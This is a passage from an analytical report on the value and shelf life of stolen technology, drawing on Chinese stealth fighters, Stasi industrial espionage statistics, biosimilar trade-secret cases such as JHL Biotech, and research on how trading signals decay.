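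The J-20's engine may still be a problem. China's intended solution is the WS-15, whose prototypes reportedly produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust, against 32,000 to 35,000 for the best versions of the older WS-10. A J-20 prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. Yet *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the upgraded J-20As that rehearsed at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s. Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that China may consider the WS-10 good enough. A commentator on Chinese state television, quoted in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026), claimed that domestic engines already let the J-20 cruise at supersonic speed, but Newdick describes this as an ability the WS-15 is meant to provide.

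Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) summarises an analysis by Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force. Ecklebe writes that engine reliability still limits how often J-20s can fly, and that the J-35 replicates features of the F-35 but emphasises hardware over adaptable software and tactics. He serves in a rival air force, and a Chinese analyst with access to the maintenance records might disagree.

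The 2019 thesis has therefore held up rather well on engines. China no longer depends on Russia for the J-20's engines, but nine years after the aircraft entered service, WS-10s still power at least some of the newest J-20s. The thesis has done less well as a guide to military power, because a country that can build 500 imperfect stealth fighters has gained a great deal, whether or not each one could beat an F-22. Gilli and Gilli never claimed that China was bound to fail, only that it could not catch up at a fraction of the time and cost. The journal went further in its summary of their article, stating that imitation "no longer saves time or money", which the article's own price comparison contradicts.

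It is unclear how much of that gain came from theft. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits most of China's military capabilities to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology, which covers much more than stolen files, and lists the difficulty of copying as one of the strategy's limits. According to The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026), outside estimates put Chinese spending on military research at $20–50 billion a year, compared with about $140 billion in the United States. Copying could explain some of that gap, but so could lower wages or errors in the estimates, since China publishes no breakdown.

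### Countering a weapon without copying it

A country can also use stolen designs to defeat a weapon rather than build one. A defender that learns the frequencies an enemy radar uses can set its existing jammers and receivers to them, perhaps within days. An aircraft's radar signature, meaning how strongly it reflects radio waves at each angle and frequency, would help the defender decide where to place its radars and which way to point them. The defender can do both without an aircraft factory or an engine that matches the American one.

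Lewis listed American systems that a Pentagon advisory board had named as compromised by Chinese espionage, including the Patriot and THAAD missile defences and the Aegis system on warships. He said the thefts helped Chinese manufacturers and also let China try to develop ways to evade or defeat these defences.

Stolen information that helps counter a weapon can stay useful for as long as the weapon is in service. The F-22 became operational in 2005 and its shape is largely fixed, so an accurate record of its radar signature would have remained valid for more than twenty years so far. Information about frequencies and software is less durable, because the owner can change them after discovering the theft. A thief who wants to counter a weapon therefore has a strong reason to keep the theft secret, and may have no reason to reveal it before a war.

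A stolen signature is most useful to a country that already has a connected air-defence network, much as stolen process documents are most useful to a company with a factory. Chinese military journals present low-frequency radars and other new sensors as ways to counter stealth, but Ecklebe, according to Military Times, considers them unproven or limited by poor accuracy, background clutter and jamming. He is more worried by the way China has linked many sensors and missiles in one network.

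Countering a weapon is often cheaper than copying it. Gady pointed out to the two researchers that a long-range anti-ship missile costs from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to a little over a million, while an American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called the objection valid but replied that the United States can also force rivals into expensive responses, as it did when the B-1 bomber drove the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence. He added that China would hardly be building carriers and fighters if it thought missiles were enough. The choice between copying and countering depends on whether a country wants to use the capability itself or only to deny it to a rival.

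### What so few cases can establish

The German and Chinese cases are a century apart in technology and involve different political systems and kinds of weapon, so no comparison of the two can isolate complexity as the cause. Gilli and Gilli chose China because it had so many advantages that, if imitation were easy, it should have been easy there. That is a sensible way to test a theory with few cases, but they already knew that Germany had matched Dreadnought and that China was struggling. A researcher who started with the Soviet bomb and a little-known failure from 1910 might have reached a different conclusion.

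The contribution of espionage is also hard to separate from that of other ways of acquiring technology. National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a history of Chinese military aviation, describes reverse engineering, purchases, joint production and spying, often at the same time. No public record traces a particular stolen file to a particular part of the J-20 fighter. Successes are probably undercounted too, because a government that uses a stolen test result to avoid a mistake leaves no physical evidence and has no reason to tell anyone. One way to address these problems is to count many small thefts instead of studying a few large weapons, as researchers have done with the files of East Germany's Stasi.

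### The best available figures

| Quantity | Figure | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to a working copy | 3–5 years for Dreadnought, 4 for the Soviet bomb, 12 for the J-20 | Measured from the original's debut, not from any theft |
| Delay from theft to service | 6–10 years from the Pentagon intrusions of 2007–2011 to the J-20 | The design was partly settled before the thefts |
| Shelf life | More than 20 years for the shape of an aircraft such as the F-22 | No one has measured a half-life |
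| Size of the haul | About 50 terabytes from Pentagon servers | Includes much besides fighter designs |
| Cost of complements | $22 billion for engines, $10 billion to restart the F-22 | Engine research also serves other aircraft |

The stolen data was about fifty times the size of the one-terabyte weight file described earlier, but nobody has published a figure for how much of it was useful.

The hypothetical fighter's 12-year delay fits the J-20 well, but its $5 billion cost was much too low. With the engine programme's $22 billion instead, and the other assumptions unchanged, a government would have to value its copy at nearly $1.8 billion a year to break even, up from about $400 million. China, whose official defence budget for 2026 is about $277 billion, could justify that sum for a fighter it considers essential, but few other countries could.

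## Statistics from East German industrial espionage

East Germany's foreign intelligence service logged what its informants sent from the West in an electronic database, which survived the state's collapse only by luck. The economists Glitz and Meyersson used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) to estimate what the stolen technology was worth to East Germany. They concluded that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

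### The records and the measure of benefit

Informants for East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, supplied 189,725 scientific and technical items between 1968 and 1989, including 15,658 in 1988. Evaluators recorded when each item arrived, who sent it and what it was about, then passed it to state enterprises or research institutes that might use it. At least half of the 2,968 informants sent four items or fewer, while the most productive one, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344.

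In an earlier version of the study, a working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) sorted this material by taking the 2,000 most common keywords and assigning as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. An item with keywords for both chemistry and microelectronics counted once in each sector. They matched 151,627 items to at least one sector, and 100,279 of those concerned computers and electronics.

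They measured the benefit by total factor productivity, the part of a sector's output that the quantity of workers and equipment does not explain. If two factories have the same staff and machines but one makes twice as much, its total factor productivity is twice as high. Better technology could be the reason, but so could better management or a steadier supply of parts. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

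growth in productivity = growth in output per worker − *α* × growth in equipment per worker

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If output per worker rises by 9% and equipment per worker by 12%, productivity has risen by about 5%. The East German figures came from Gerhard Heske's reconstruction of the national accounts, which used confidential internal records because officials were more likely to manipulate the published ones.

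### Separating espionage from other causes

The main regression relates the number of items a sector received over three years, per million euros of its output, to the change in the West–East productivity gap over the next three years. It controls for the initial gap and for patent applications on both sides, a proxy for research spending. It also removes fixed differences between sectors and anything that affected every sector in the same year. It therefore tests whether a sector did better than usual after its informants had sent more than usual.

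Estimates in the online appendix to Glitz and Meyersson's published article imply that the ratio of West German to East German productivity was about 5% smaller for each extra item of information received per million euros of output. Sectors received an average of 1.5 items per million euros.

The Stasi may have spied most in sectors where it expected East Germany to fall behind, or collected more where Western firms were inventing more. Either would distort the estimate of how espionage affected productivity. Economists address this with an instrument, something that changes the amount of espionage but has no other link to productivity. The first instrument was the flow of information from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had placed before it could know which sectors would matter later. The second was the loss of productive informants who stopped reporting, in many cases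 probably because they had retired or changed jobs.

With these instruments, the reduction for each extra item rose to about 7% and 11%. However, there are only sixteen sectors, and a significance test designed for small numbers gives both results a *p*-value of about 0.15, compared with 0.01 for the simple regression. The instruments therefore give some reassurance about the direction of the effect, but much less about its size.

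In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson also ran placebo tests, in which they replaced East Germany with each of 18 other developed countries. The Stasi shared nothing with countries such as Finland or Japan, so the information it stole should not predict whether they caught up with West Germany. None of the 18 showed a statistically significant narrowing of the gap, and the pooled estimate was less than half of East Germany's and indistinguishable from zero. The individual tests are weak, though. The estimates for the United States, Portugal and Japan were slightly larger than East Germany's, but far too imprecise to support any conclusion.

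A check in the appendix is more worrying. The effect remains when Glitz and Meyersson divide the number of items by a sector's output in an earlier year or by its average output, but they cannot distinguish it from zero when they divide by the number of workers or use the plain number of items. Their economic model gives a reason to divide by output, but a reader who doubts the model also has reason to doubt the result.

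### The size of the gain

The 13.3% refers to the ratio of East German to West German productivity. If East Germany had reached 40% of the West German level, it would have reached only about 35% without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15% over productivity without espionage, and estimates the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

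The working paper estimates that the West–East gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger, a figure that isn't directly comparable with the published 13.3%. Converted to the published measure, the working paper's estimate is a ratio about 6% lower, so the estimated benefit more than doubled before publication. Another version from 2017, which the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* summarises, estimated that the gap would have been 9.5% larger. All three versions used the same Stasi database, so the increase presumably came from changes in method, which is a good reason to treat 13.3% as a rough figure.

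Ten billion euros a year averages about 66,000 euros per matched item. The spying itself was cheap. A former head of the intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that its operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year. But that budget excludes the factories, machines and engineers that turned the material into products. The comparison therefore shows a high return on stealing the material, but is little guide to the return once the cost of using it is included.

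### Which items helped

From 1980, the Stasi's evaluators graded many items for quality. They rated two-thirds of the graded items average and only 2.8% (roughly 2,000) very valuable. According to the Glitz and Meyersson working paper, a very valuable item had about 80 times the mean effect across all items. Items graded average or valuable, which made up most of the collection, had no measurable effect.

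The pattern is not entirely consistent, because items with a low grade also seemed to help. Some items may also have received the top grade because they had already proved useful. In the last years of the programme, evaluators who graded an item after its arrival typically did so about four months later, by which time they may have heard from the enterprise that received it. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a theft by its volume. The 66,000 euros per item is an average over a few very useful documents and a great many useless ones, and the same could be true of what Chinese hackers reached on Pentagon servers.

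Sectors closer to the West German level gained more from each item. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into quarters by the size of the initial gap. The effect per item was about twelve times as large in the quarter nearest to West Germany as in the quarter furthest behind, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They attribute this to industries already near the Western level being better able to absorb what they received. Ordinary research seems to follow the opposite pattern, since earlier studies found larger returns in industries further from the frontier.

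The pattern could also reflect how many items each sector received. The sectors nearest to West Germany were mostly energy, mining, petroleum and food, which received few items for their size. Electronics was far behind and received more items per euro of output than any other sector. If the first few documents on a subject help more than the thousandth, the same pattern would appear even if engineers in every sector were equally able to use them. The estimates also rise all the way to the nearest quarter, whereas theory would put the largest gains at a middling distance.

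A small effect per item could still add up. In electronics, West German productivity exceeded East Germany's by 376% in 1972 and by 416% in 1989. The working paper estimates that the 1989 gap would have been 562% without espionage, so some 100,000 items slowed East Germany's relative decline in electronics but did not reverse it.

### How soon the benefit came

The online appendix offers indirect evidence on how long items took to raise productivity. Each extra item is estimated to reduce the productivity ratio by about 3% over one year, 5% over three years and 3% over five. Only the three-year estimate is statistically secure. The figures suggest that some of the benefit arrived within a few years, which is plausible for a factory that was already running and needed only a better process. They do not isolate the delay between receiving an item and first using it. In the three-year version,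 an item could arrive up to six years before the end of the period in which it might have raised productivity.

On 11 February 1986, East Germany's Politburo approved a project to make a one-megabit memory chip, according to the German weekly Jungle World. On 27 November, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state-owned optics and electronics company, applied to the Stasi for "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip". Such requests were a normal way to order stolen technology, and Zeiss worked so closely with the Stasi that the Stasi had a branch office at the company.

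The Stasi aimed to fill the order in 1987 but was late. On 27 May 1988, an informant code-named Zelter delivered information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits, followed by a memory chip on 22 June. Another informant, Joker, acquired the technology for the one-megabit chip on 3 September. The historian Kristie Macrakis pieced the case together from the database and found the order recorded as partly fulfilled.

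Zeiss waited 18 to 21 months before it received the main deliveries. Delay to first use is usually measured from the theft, which leaves out this wait. The wait matters to a thief who needs one particular secret and has to find somebody with access to it. Meanwhile, Zeiss and a firm in Dresden developed much of the production equipment themselves, including electron-beam writers and ion etchers. The first working samples appeared less than three years after the Politburo's decision, and pilot production began in 1989, when planning for a four-megabit chip was already under way.

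It is hard to say how much the stolen material contributed. As with China's J-20 fighter, many of the known deliveries came when the project was well advanced. They could have helped engineers correct a process but probably came too late to help them choose one. East Germany had done better with an earlier generation of technology. By 1970 its specialists had obtained and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

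### Did the programme succeed?

Macrakis spent years in the Stasi archives and concluded that its scientific espionage ultimately failed. She argued that good science needs openness, while an intelligence service has to keep its sources secret. As the state put more into stealing technology, its own capacity to invent suffered. She acknowledged early successes but thought espionage reached its limits in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country turned to advanced computing and the memory chip.

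The statistics support part of Macrakis's argument. In the published appendix, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that one extra stolen item per million euros of output reduced later East German patent applications by 0.14 per million euros, compared with an average of about 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because an enterprise that copies a Western design has nothing new to patent even if its engineers work as hard as before. But the finding fits what she saw in the files.

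The two economists still call the programme a success when they count the whole flow of information. In their working paper's simulation without espionage, East Germany does more research of its own, which makes up for about a quarter of the productivity it loses by not spying. The simulation relies on a statistically weak link between patents and productivity, so the true share could be quite different.

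Much of the disagreement is about the standard of success. Glitz and Meyersson compare East Germany with how it would have done without spies, while Macrakis compares it with its ambition to become a leader in computing. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader, which is close to Macrakis's view. Macrakis welcomed the study, saying "They basically quantified what I did" in remarks that Georgia Tech reproduced. Neither side has measured the longer-term effects of relying on espionage. After 1990 East German firms lost their supply of stolen technology and had to compete with Western firms that had decades of research experience. Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether dependence on espionage contributed to the region's poor performance.

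### Limits of the evidence

The study covers one planned economy, where the state could pass a stolen process to its own enterprises with little risk of a lawsuit. East Germany also faced a Western embargo on advanced technology. Stolen plans for a machine should be worth more to a country that can't buy or license it, so a country with normal trade might gain less from espionage. Within East Germany, however, espionage helped about as much in sectors with relatively high imports as in sectors with low imports.

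All the estimates are averages over whole sectors, so they cannot show what any single document was worth or which factory used it. The study also does not measure shelf life, because its model assumes that stolen knowledge loses negligible value over time. That assumption may be reasonable for making polyester but is doubtful for memory chips.

"Military technology" was the second most common keyword in the database, but the 16 sectors exclude military and aerospace material, so the results do not cover weapons designs as such. The chemicals sector is the closest match for drug manufacturing, but it includes far more than drugs. The study has no sector comparable to trading code or model weights.

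## Regulatory and court records on stolen drug data

East German factories could use a stolen process as soon as their engineers understood it. A drug company with stolen data must also get a regulator's approval before it sells the drug, and it may have to wait for the original maker's patents to expire. Regulators and courts keep records of these steps, so the delay between theft and sale is easier to reconstruct for drugs than for weapons.

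### From stolen documents to a medicine on sale

Most tablets contain small molecules, which chemists can synthesise. A company that wants to sell a generic copy needs a reliable synthesis, a factory that passes inspection and usually a bioequivalence study, but it does not have to prove again that the drug works. In a bioequivalence study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both the copy and the original while researchers measure the drug in their blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally wants the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their exposures to the two versions to fall between 80% and 125%.

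The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that a generic drug takes three to five years and $1–5 million to develop. Stolen documents save little of that time or money once a drug is on the market, because the patents disclose the molecule and usually a way to make it, and anyone can buy the tablets and analyse them.

Biosimilars are much harder. The same 2009 report estimated that they take eight to ten years to develop and cost $100–200 million. The developer first needs its own cell line, because the finished medicine contains none of the original maker's cells. It then has to move production from small flasks to tanks that hold thousands of litres, where slight changes in temperature or acidity can alter the protein. Inspectors check that the factory follows written procedures and makes every batch alike. Finally, the developer compares its product with the original in the laboratory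 and in people. The FDA aims to review a biosimilar application in about a year, and a rejection means another round of review.

Stolen documents can help with most of these steps. Genentech (2018) said in a court motion against JHL Biotech that a rival with its test procedures would know exactly how to run each test and which results had satisfied regulators, neither of which is public. It also argued that a company opening a factory with Genentech's operating procedures could avoid years of testing and probably win approval months or years sooner. Genentech was trying to persuade a judge that the theft was harmful, so its claims are better read as upper estimates.

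Stolen documents cannot replace the tests that a company copying a drug has to run on its own product. The company would also find it very hard to pass off stolen trial results as its own, because inspectors can ask the clinics for patients' records.

Patents also protect the original maker, normally for 20 years from filing. But companies file long before a drug reaches the market, and US law restores only some of the lost time. The FDA separately grants exclusivity, a period in which it will not approve a copy that relies on the original maker's data. Exclusivity lasts five years from first approval for a new small molecule and 12 for a new biologic. The European Union has long given both types about ten years.

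Exclusivity was not much of an obstacle to JHL. The four Genentech drugs it copied had received FDA approval between 1993 and 2004, so even the newest reached the end of its twelve-year exclusivity in 2016. The drugs' ages also give a rough idea of how long stolen documents stay useful. When the thefts began in 2013, Avastin had been on the US market for nine years and Pulmozyme for almost 20, yet JHL still wanted the documents. A biologic's maker needs regulators' approval for major changes to its manufacturing process, which helps keep old documents accurate.

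### Regulators lower the barrier

The FDA used to require most biosimilars to go through a comparative efficacy study, in which some patients take the copy and others the original. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) says these studies typically enroll 400 to 600 people, cost an average of $25 million and take up to three years. Mondaq's *New FDA Guidance Could Speed Biosimilar Approvals and Cut Costs* cites a similar US health department estimate of $24 million and one to three years.

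On 29 October 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would let many developers skip this study and rely instead on laboratory comparisons and pharmacokinetic data, which show how the body absorbs and clears the drug. To qualify, the product must be highly purified, laboratory tests must be able to characterise it well, and a pharmacokinetic study must be feasible, according to Drug Topics' *FDA Releases Biosimilar Guidance Pushing to Streamline Development* (2025). The draft contains no hard rules on when the FDA will waive the study, so National Law Review's *New FDA Guidance Could Speed Biosimilar Approvals and Cut Costs* (2025) advises developers to expect case-by-case decisions.

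The FDA had been trying for years to reduce the need for such studies, and its draft covers only therapeutic proteins, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars*. The European Medicines Agency had published a similar draft in April 2025, as Eckford (2025) reports in *FDA draft guidance on biosimilars offers "regulatory relief"*. In August 2026, An Da-ha (2026) wrote on the Korean news site Newsway that the FDA was moving towards requiring efficacy studies only where there was a scientific need. She expected more companies to enter the market because many biologics losing their patents had no biosimilar in development.

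The hypothetical drug in the earlier model had a delay of seven years and a half-life of ten. Removing a three-year study would cut the delay to four years and raise the usable fraction from 0.62 to 0.76. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the thief's total would rise from $181 million to about $300 million, slightly more than the remaining $275 million of costs. If the study took only one year, removing it would raise the total to about $214 million, and the theft would still lose money.

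However, lawful competitors can also skip the study. If the extra competition shortened the half-life from ten years to seven, the thief's undiscounted total would fall from $888 million before the change to about $680 million, even with the shorter delay. Faster approval could therefore make stolen data less valuable.

As regulators give more weight to laboratory comparisons, the original maker's test procedures become more useful to a thief, who can copy a laboratory method but not a study of 500 patients. Test procedures were a large part of what JHL took.

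### What JHL could and could not do

JHL's founders started the company in December 2012. By mid-2013 Xanthe Lam, the Genentech scientist they secretly employed, was downloading documents for them and sorting them into folders such as "Pulmozyme_JHL". Her emails, quoted in Genentech's motion, show how quickly a company can use some kinds of drug data. On 23 December 2013 she sent her husband Allen, a consultant to JHL, a procedure for testing the potency of Pulmozyme, an inhaled medicine for cystic fibrosis. Fifteen days later he circulated it on JHL letterhead, with the same equipment, concentrations and order of steps. He told colleagues that the test was lengthy but American and European regulators already knew and accepted it.

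Understanding the documents took longer. When Allen asked about the acceptable limits in a test for Rituxan, a cancer drug, his wife replied, "Skype me to explain it to you. It is difficult to explain by writing." She spent December 2013 in JHL's laboratory in Taiwan. From May 2014 to November 2016 she spoke almost weekly with John Chan, a new PhD graduate with no experience in the field whom JHL had made head of its Pulmozyme project. Another recruit, James Quach, downloaded hundreds of Genentech's manufacturing procedures in 2017 before he left for JHL's new factory in Wuhan. Once there, he found that he needed more.

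Even with this help, JHL gave up on its first copy of Pulmozyme in 2014 and started a second. The documents may have helped it avoid some mistakes, but evidently didn't prevent them all.

European regulators approved a clinical trial of JHL's Rituxan copy in February 2016, more than two and a half years after the downloads began. By October 2018 JHL had permission in China for large, late-stage (Phase III) trials of its copies of Rituxan and Avastin, another cancer drug. Genentech called this pace "markedly unusual" for a start-up that had about 90 employees in 2015. It also cited a 2014 presentation in which JHL put its schedule for developing Pulmozyme tests six to twelve months ahead of the industry norm. That is the most specific figure for JHL's head start, but it covers only test development, and JHL prepared the slides to impress a potential partner.

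Despite its head start, JHL trailed Celltrion, a South Korean company that won European approval for a biosimilar of Rituxan in February 2017. That was about 17 months before JHL announced that it had permission to run its own Phase III trial in China. JHL would have entered a market where prices had already begun to fall.

In 2018 JHL had not finished late-stage trials or won approval to sell any of the four drugs. After Genentech sued, it was also unclear whether JHL had the right to continue. Pink Sheet's *Fate Of JHL Biotech's Biosimilars Uncertain* (2019) reports that in March 2019 Judge William Alsup barred JHL from developing or selling biosimilars that relied on Genentech's documents. BioCentury's *Judge grants Genentech some relief as JHL trade secret case moves forward* (2019) reports that he declined to halt JHL's biosimilar work outright. JHL could therefore continue only with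 work that did not rely on the documents. It would have been difficult to prove that any work met this condition, because JHL's staff had rewritten specifications to match Genentech's.

JHL settled later that year. In the formal agreement of June 2020, it stated that it had abandoned all its copies of the four drugs, including the Pulmozyme candidate it had dropped in 2014, according to the law firm Goodwin (2020). JHL had put several years of its own work into these products, and it lost that work because it had used the stolen documents. BioSpace's *JHL's Judas Kiss* reports that the company survived under the name Eden Biologics with one product in clinical trials. Each founder received a year and a day in prison, according to Big Molecule Watch's *JHL Biotech Co-Founders Sentenced to Jail for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2022).

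Investors had put money into JHL long before any of this. Sanofi had invested $101 million, and in May 2018 JHL announced that it had raised another $106 million. It was also planning to raise $250 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange. It is impossible to say how much of the money raised was attracted by the stolen documents, but the founders admitted that Sanofi would not have invested if it had known about the documents.

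### What were GlaxoSmithKline's documents worth?

Yu Xue's case involved earlier-stage material and much less progress. *United States of America v. Yu Xue* (Chief Judge Chagares, 2022) describes about 200 documents that she took from GlaxoSmithKline for Renopharma, the company she had set up with Tao Li and others. The documents covered roughly a dozen products in development, including an antibody against cancer, and some were confidential applications to begin clinical trials.

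The documents also described three platforms, standard procedures for developing antibodies and related drugs. Prosecutors argued that Renopharma could use a platform to make its own drugs more cheaply, even if it never copied one of GlaxoSmithKline's. A platform is therefore easier for another company to use than data on one product, but that company still needs scientists, laboratories and a promising drug of its own. By the time of the arrests, Renopharma had existed for three and a half years and had developed nothing from the documents.

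Prosecutors said the defendants had replaced GlaxoSmithKline's name with Renopharma's in a document on the cancer antibody. The defence said the defendants never intended to develop that antibody. Its scientific expert testified that much of the stolen information was already in textbooks or GlaxoSmithKline's patent applications. If he was right, many of the documents had little value left as secrets when Xue took them.

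At sentencing, the government claimed a loss of more than $1 billion, or about $5 million a document, while the defence put the loss at zero. Prosecutors needed to prove only that the loss exceeded $550 million to trigger the largest increase under the federal sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommended life imprisonment for both defendants on the government's figure and 12 to 18 months for Xue on the defence's, so both sides had strong reasons to choose extreme numbers.

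The trial court accepted a loss figure of zero, and the appeals court agreed. As in Yihao Pu's appeal, the question was how much financial harm the defendants meant to cause, not what the documents were worth. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *United States v. Xue* (2020) records that prosecutors had tried to prove only the cost of developing the information and its market value. The court added that even if Xue and Li had intended harm, they had sufficiently rebutted the government's valuation, but it did not set another value for the documents. Xue was sentenced to eight months in prison, and Li to the 59 days he had already served.

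The court also found that Renopharma had not used the documents to attract investors, and it dismissed the company's financial projections as puffery. JHL's founders, by contrast, had laboratories, a factory and real trials to show Sanofi. A thief who only wants investment may therefore still need some complementary assets first.

### Uses that need no approval

Someone who learns a trial's results before the public can profit without making a drug. In July 2008 Sidney Gilman, a neurologist who chaired the safety committee for a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, leaked disappointing results to Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital, and emailed him a slide presentation on 17 July. On 21 July the fund began selling its shares in Elan and Wyeth, the companies developing the drug, and it also bet that their prices would fall. The companies announced the results on 29 July.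 US authorities put the fund's profits and avoided losses at about $275 million.

The delay to first use was four days, and the information kept most of its value for 12 days before losing nearly all of it overnight. The complementary assets were a brokerage account and a great deal of money, which SAC already had. The value density was very high, since a file small enough to email brought in more than JHL raised from Sanofi and its 2018 investors combined. Other results would have been worth far less, because the gain depends on how much the announcement moves the share price and how many shares the trader can buy or sell beforehand.

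Gilman was an insider, but hackers have looked for the same kind of information. The security company FireEye reported in 2014 that a group it called FIN4 had targeted the email of more than 100 organisations, mostly health care and drug companies, apparently to trade on what it read. FireEye did not trace the trades, so it could not say how much the group had earned.

Stolen data can also bring in money quickly through extortion. Criminals who stole data from Cencora, an American drug distributor, received $75 million in March 2024, the month after the company discovered the theft, according to Bloomberg. The files included patients' personal details, which would not help anyone make a drug.

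### Does a more lenient country remove the barrier?

A country that seldom enforces foreign companies' trade secret rights can protect a thief from lawsuits, but its drug regulator may still demand evidence. JHL needed a manufacturing certificate in Taiwan and permission for each clinical trial in China, even though it was building a factory there.

Some regulators have had looser approval requirements. India approved a copy of Rituxan in 2007, five years before it introduced detailed guidelines for biosimilars. Dr. Reddy's made the copy lawfully, but a thief could in principle have taken the same route. The thief would still have needed a cell line and a factory, and the Indian approval would not have allowed sales in the United States or the European Union. Looser requirements therefore let a thief start selling sooner, but in a smaller market.

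Where the people involved live can matter more than where the factory is. JHL operated in Taiwan and China, but its founders had homes in California, so American prosecutors could easily pursue them. A company with no staff, investors or sales in the United States might have kept its cell lines and continued.

### How far the records can be trusted

Court records cover only thieves who were caught, so, like the histories of copied weapons, they miss cases where stolen secrets were used successfully and nobody found out. Genentech learned of the JHL scheme from an anonymous tip in October 2016, more than three years after it began. Without the tip, the scheme might never have reached court. The JHL and Renopharma cases may therefore make stolen drug data look less useful than it is.

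Neither case produced a neutral estimate of the time saved. The defendants pleaded guilty and JHL settled, so no court had to decide how long the work would have taken without the documents. JHL had nothing on sale after more than five years, but the lawsuit ended its projects before they could succeed or fail, so the records don't show how long it would have needed.

| Quantity | Figure | Chief weakness |
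|---|---|---|
| Delay to use a test procedure | 15 days at JHL | One document, by Genentech's account |
| Delay to a product on sale | More than 5 years at JHL; normally 8–10 for a biosimilar and 3–5 for a generic | JHL never finished; the normal figures date from 2009 |
| Head start | 6–12 months on laboratory tests | From JHL's own promotional slides |
| Delay to trade on trial results | 4 days | One unusually large case |
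| Shelf life of manufacturing documents | At least 9–20 years after a drug's launch | Inferred from what JHL chose to steal |
| Shelf life of trial results | 12 days in the Elan case | Depends on the date of the announcement |
| Size | About 200 documents in Xue's case, hundreds in JHL's | Many may have been useless |
| Cost of complementary assets | $100–200 million for a biosimilar, $1–5 million for a generic | Old estimates; skipping an efficacy study saves about $25 million |

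The hypothetical seven-year delay looks reasonable for a thief who saves a year or two on a biosimilar, but the $300 million cost was probably too high. At $150 million, the theft would make a small profit even after discounting, if nobody found out.

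## Measurements of how fast trading signals lose value

Traders often say their code goes out of date within months, while a biologics maker can use the same manufacturing documents for a decade or more. Economists have measured how fast some trading signals lose value, so there is better evidence on how long trading code stays useful than there is for drug data or weapons designs. But the measurements cover only predictions, which are one part of a trading system.

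### Why a signal stops making money

Suppose a signal predicts that a share priced at $100 will reach $101 within an hour. The signal's owner starts buying, which pushes up the price, and pays $100.20 on average. If a rival with the same prediction buys first, the owner may pay $100.70 and earn 30 cents a share instead of 80. As more firms find the signal, they buy sooner and in larger amounts, until the price moves almost as soon as the information appears and the profit no longer covers the cost of trading.

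Signals can also fail without competition. For example, a signal that depends on a pension fund selling shares on the last day of every month can stop working if the fund changes its schedule. Other signals never worked and only fit old prices by luck. A researcher who tests thousands of rules will find some like this, and they will fail as soon as someone trades on them.

Traders say "alpha decay" both when a single forecast loses value and when the rule that produces the forecasts becomes less accurate. A forecast of the next minute's price is worthless after a minute, but the rule behind it might keep producing good forecasts for years. The files that Yihao Pu took from Citadel held forecasts, whereas a thief who copies the rule can generate new ones every day.

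### Signals, models and infrastructure

Trading code has roughly three layers. Signals make individual predictions. A model combines many signals into one forecast, usually by giving each a weight. Infrastructure code reads prices from the exchanges, sends orders and limits the system's risk.

Headlands Technologies, a Chicago trading firm, calls its small predictive functions "atoms" and the models it builds from them "alphas". Most traders use "alphas" for the signals themselves. Dolmetsch (2025), in *Quant Firm's $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case*, repeats a hypothetical example from the firm's court papers. A group of atoms might predict that futures on precious metals beginning with P usually fall at 2:30 on Tuesday afternoons and recover two minutes later. The alpha would sell platinum and palladium at 2:29 and buy them back at 2:31.

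A single half-life describes a whole trading system rather poorly. When one signal fails, a firm can lower that signal's weight and add new signals. Even without repairs, a combination of signals with different half-lives loses value quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, suppose a model has two signals that initially earn the same amount, one with a half-life of three months and the other with a half-life of two years. The model's earnings fall by 29% in the first three months. After a year, 38% of the earnings remain, compared with the 25% that extrapolating from those three months would predict, and they take another year to fall to 25%. A thief who starts late therefore still gets most of the benefit of the durable signals.

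Infrastructure code should last longest, because its usefulness doesn't depend on what rivals know. Firms have to update it when an exchange changes its message formats or faster hardware arrives, but not when a competitor discovers a signal. Economists can recalculate the returns of a published signal from historical prices, but nobody outside the trading firms can check whether infrastructure code lasts longest, because the firms do not release their models or infrastructure for study.

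### What happened to published predictors

R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 predictors from academic journals, such as the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising. For each predictor, they calculated the monthly return from buying the shares it favoured and betting against those it disfavoured. They compared these returns across three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the gap between the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication.

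Compared with the original data, returns were 26% lower in the gap before publication and 58% lower after it. A predictor that had earned 1% a month would therefore have earned 0.74% before publication and 0.42% afterwards. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper estimate of how much luck had inflated the original results. The further drop, about 43% of the remaining return, probably came from investors who read the research and traded on it. The average predictor still earned a return for years after publication.

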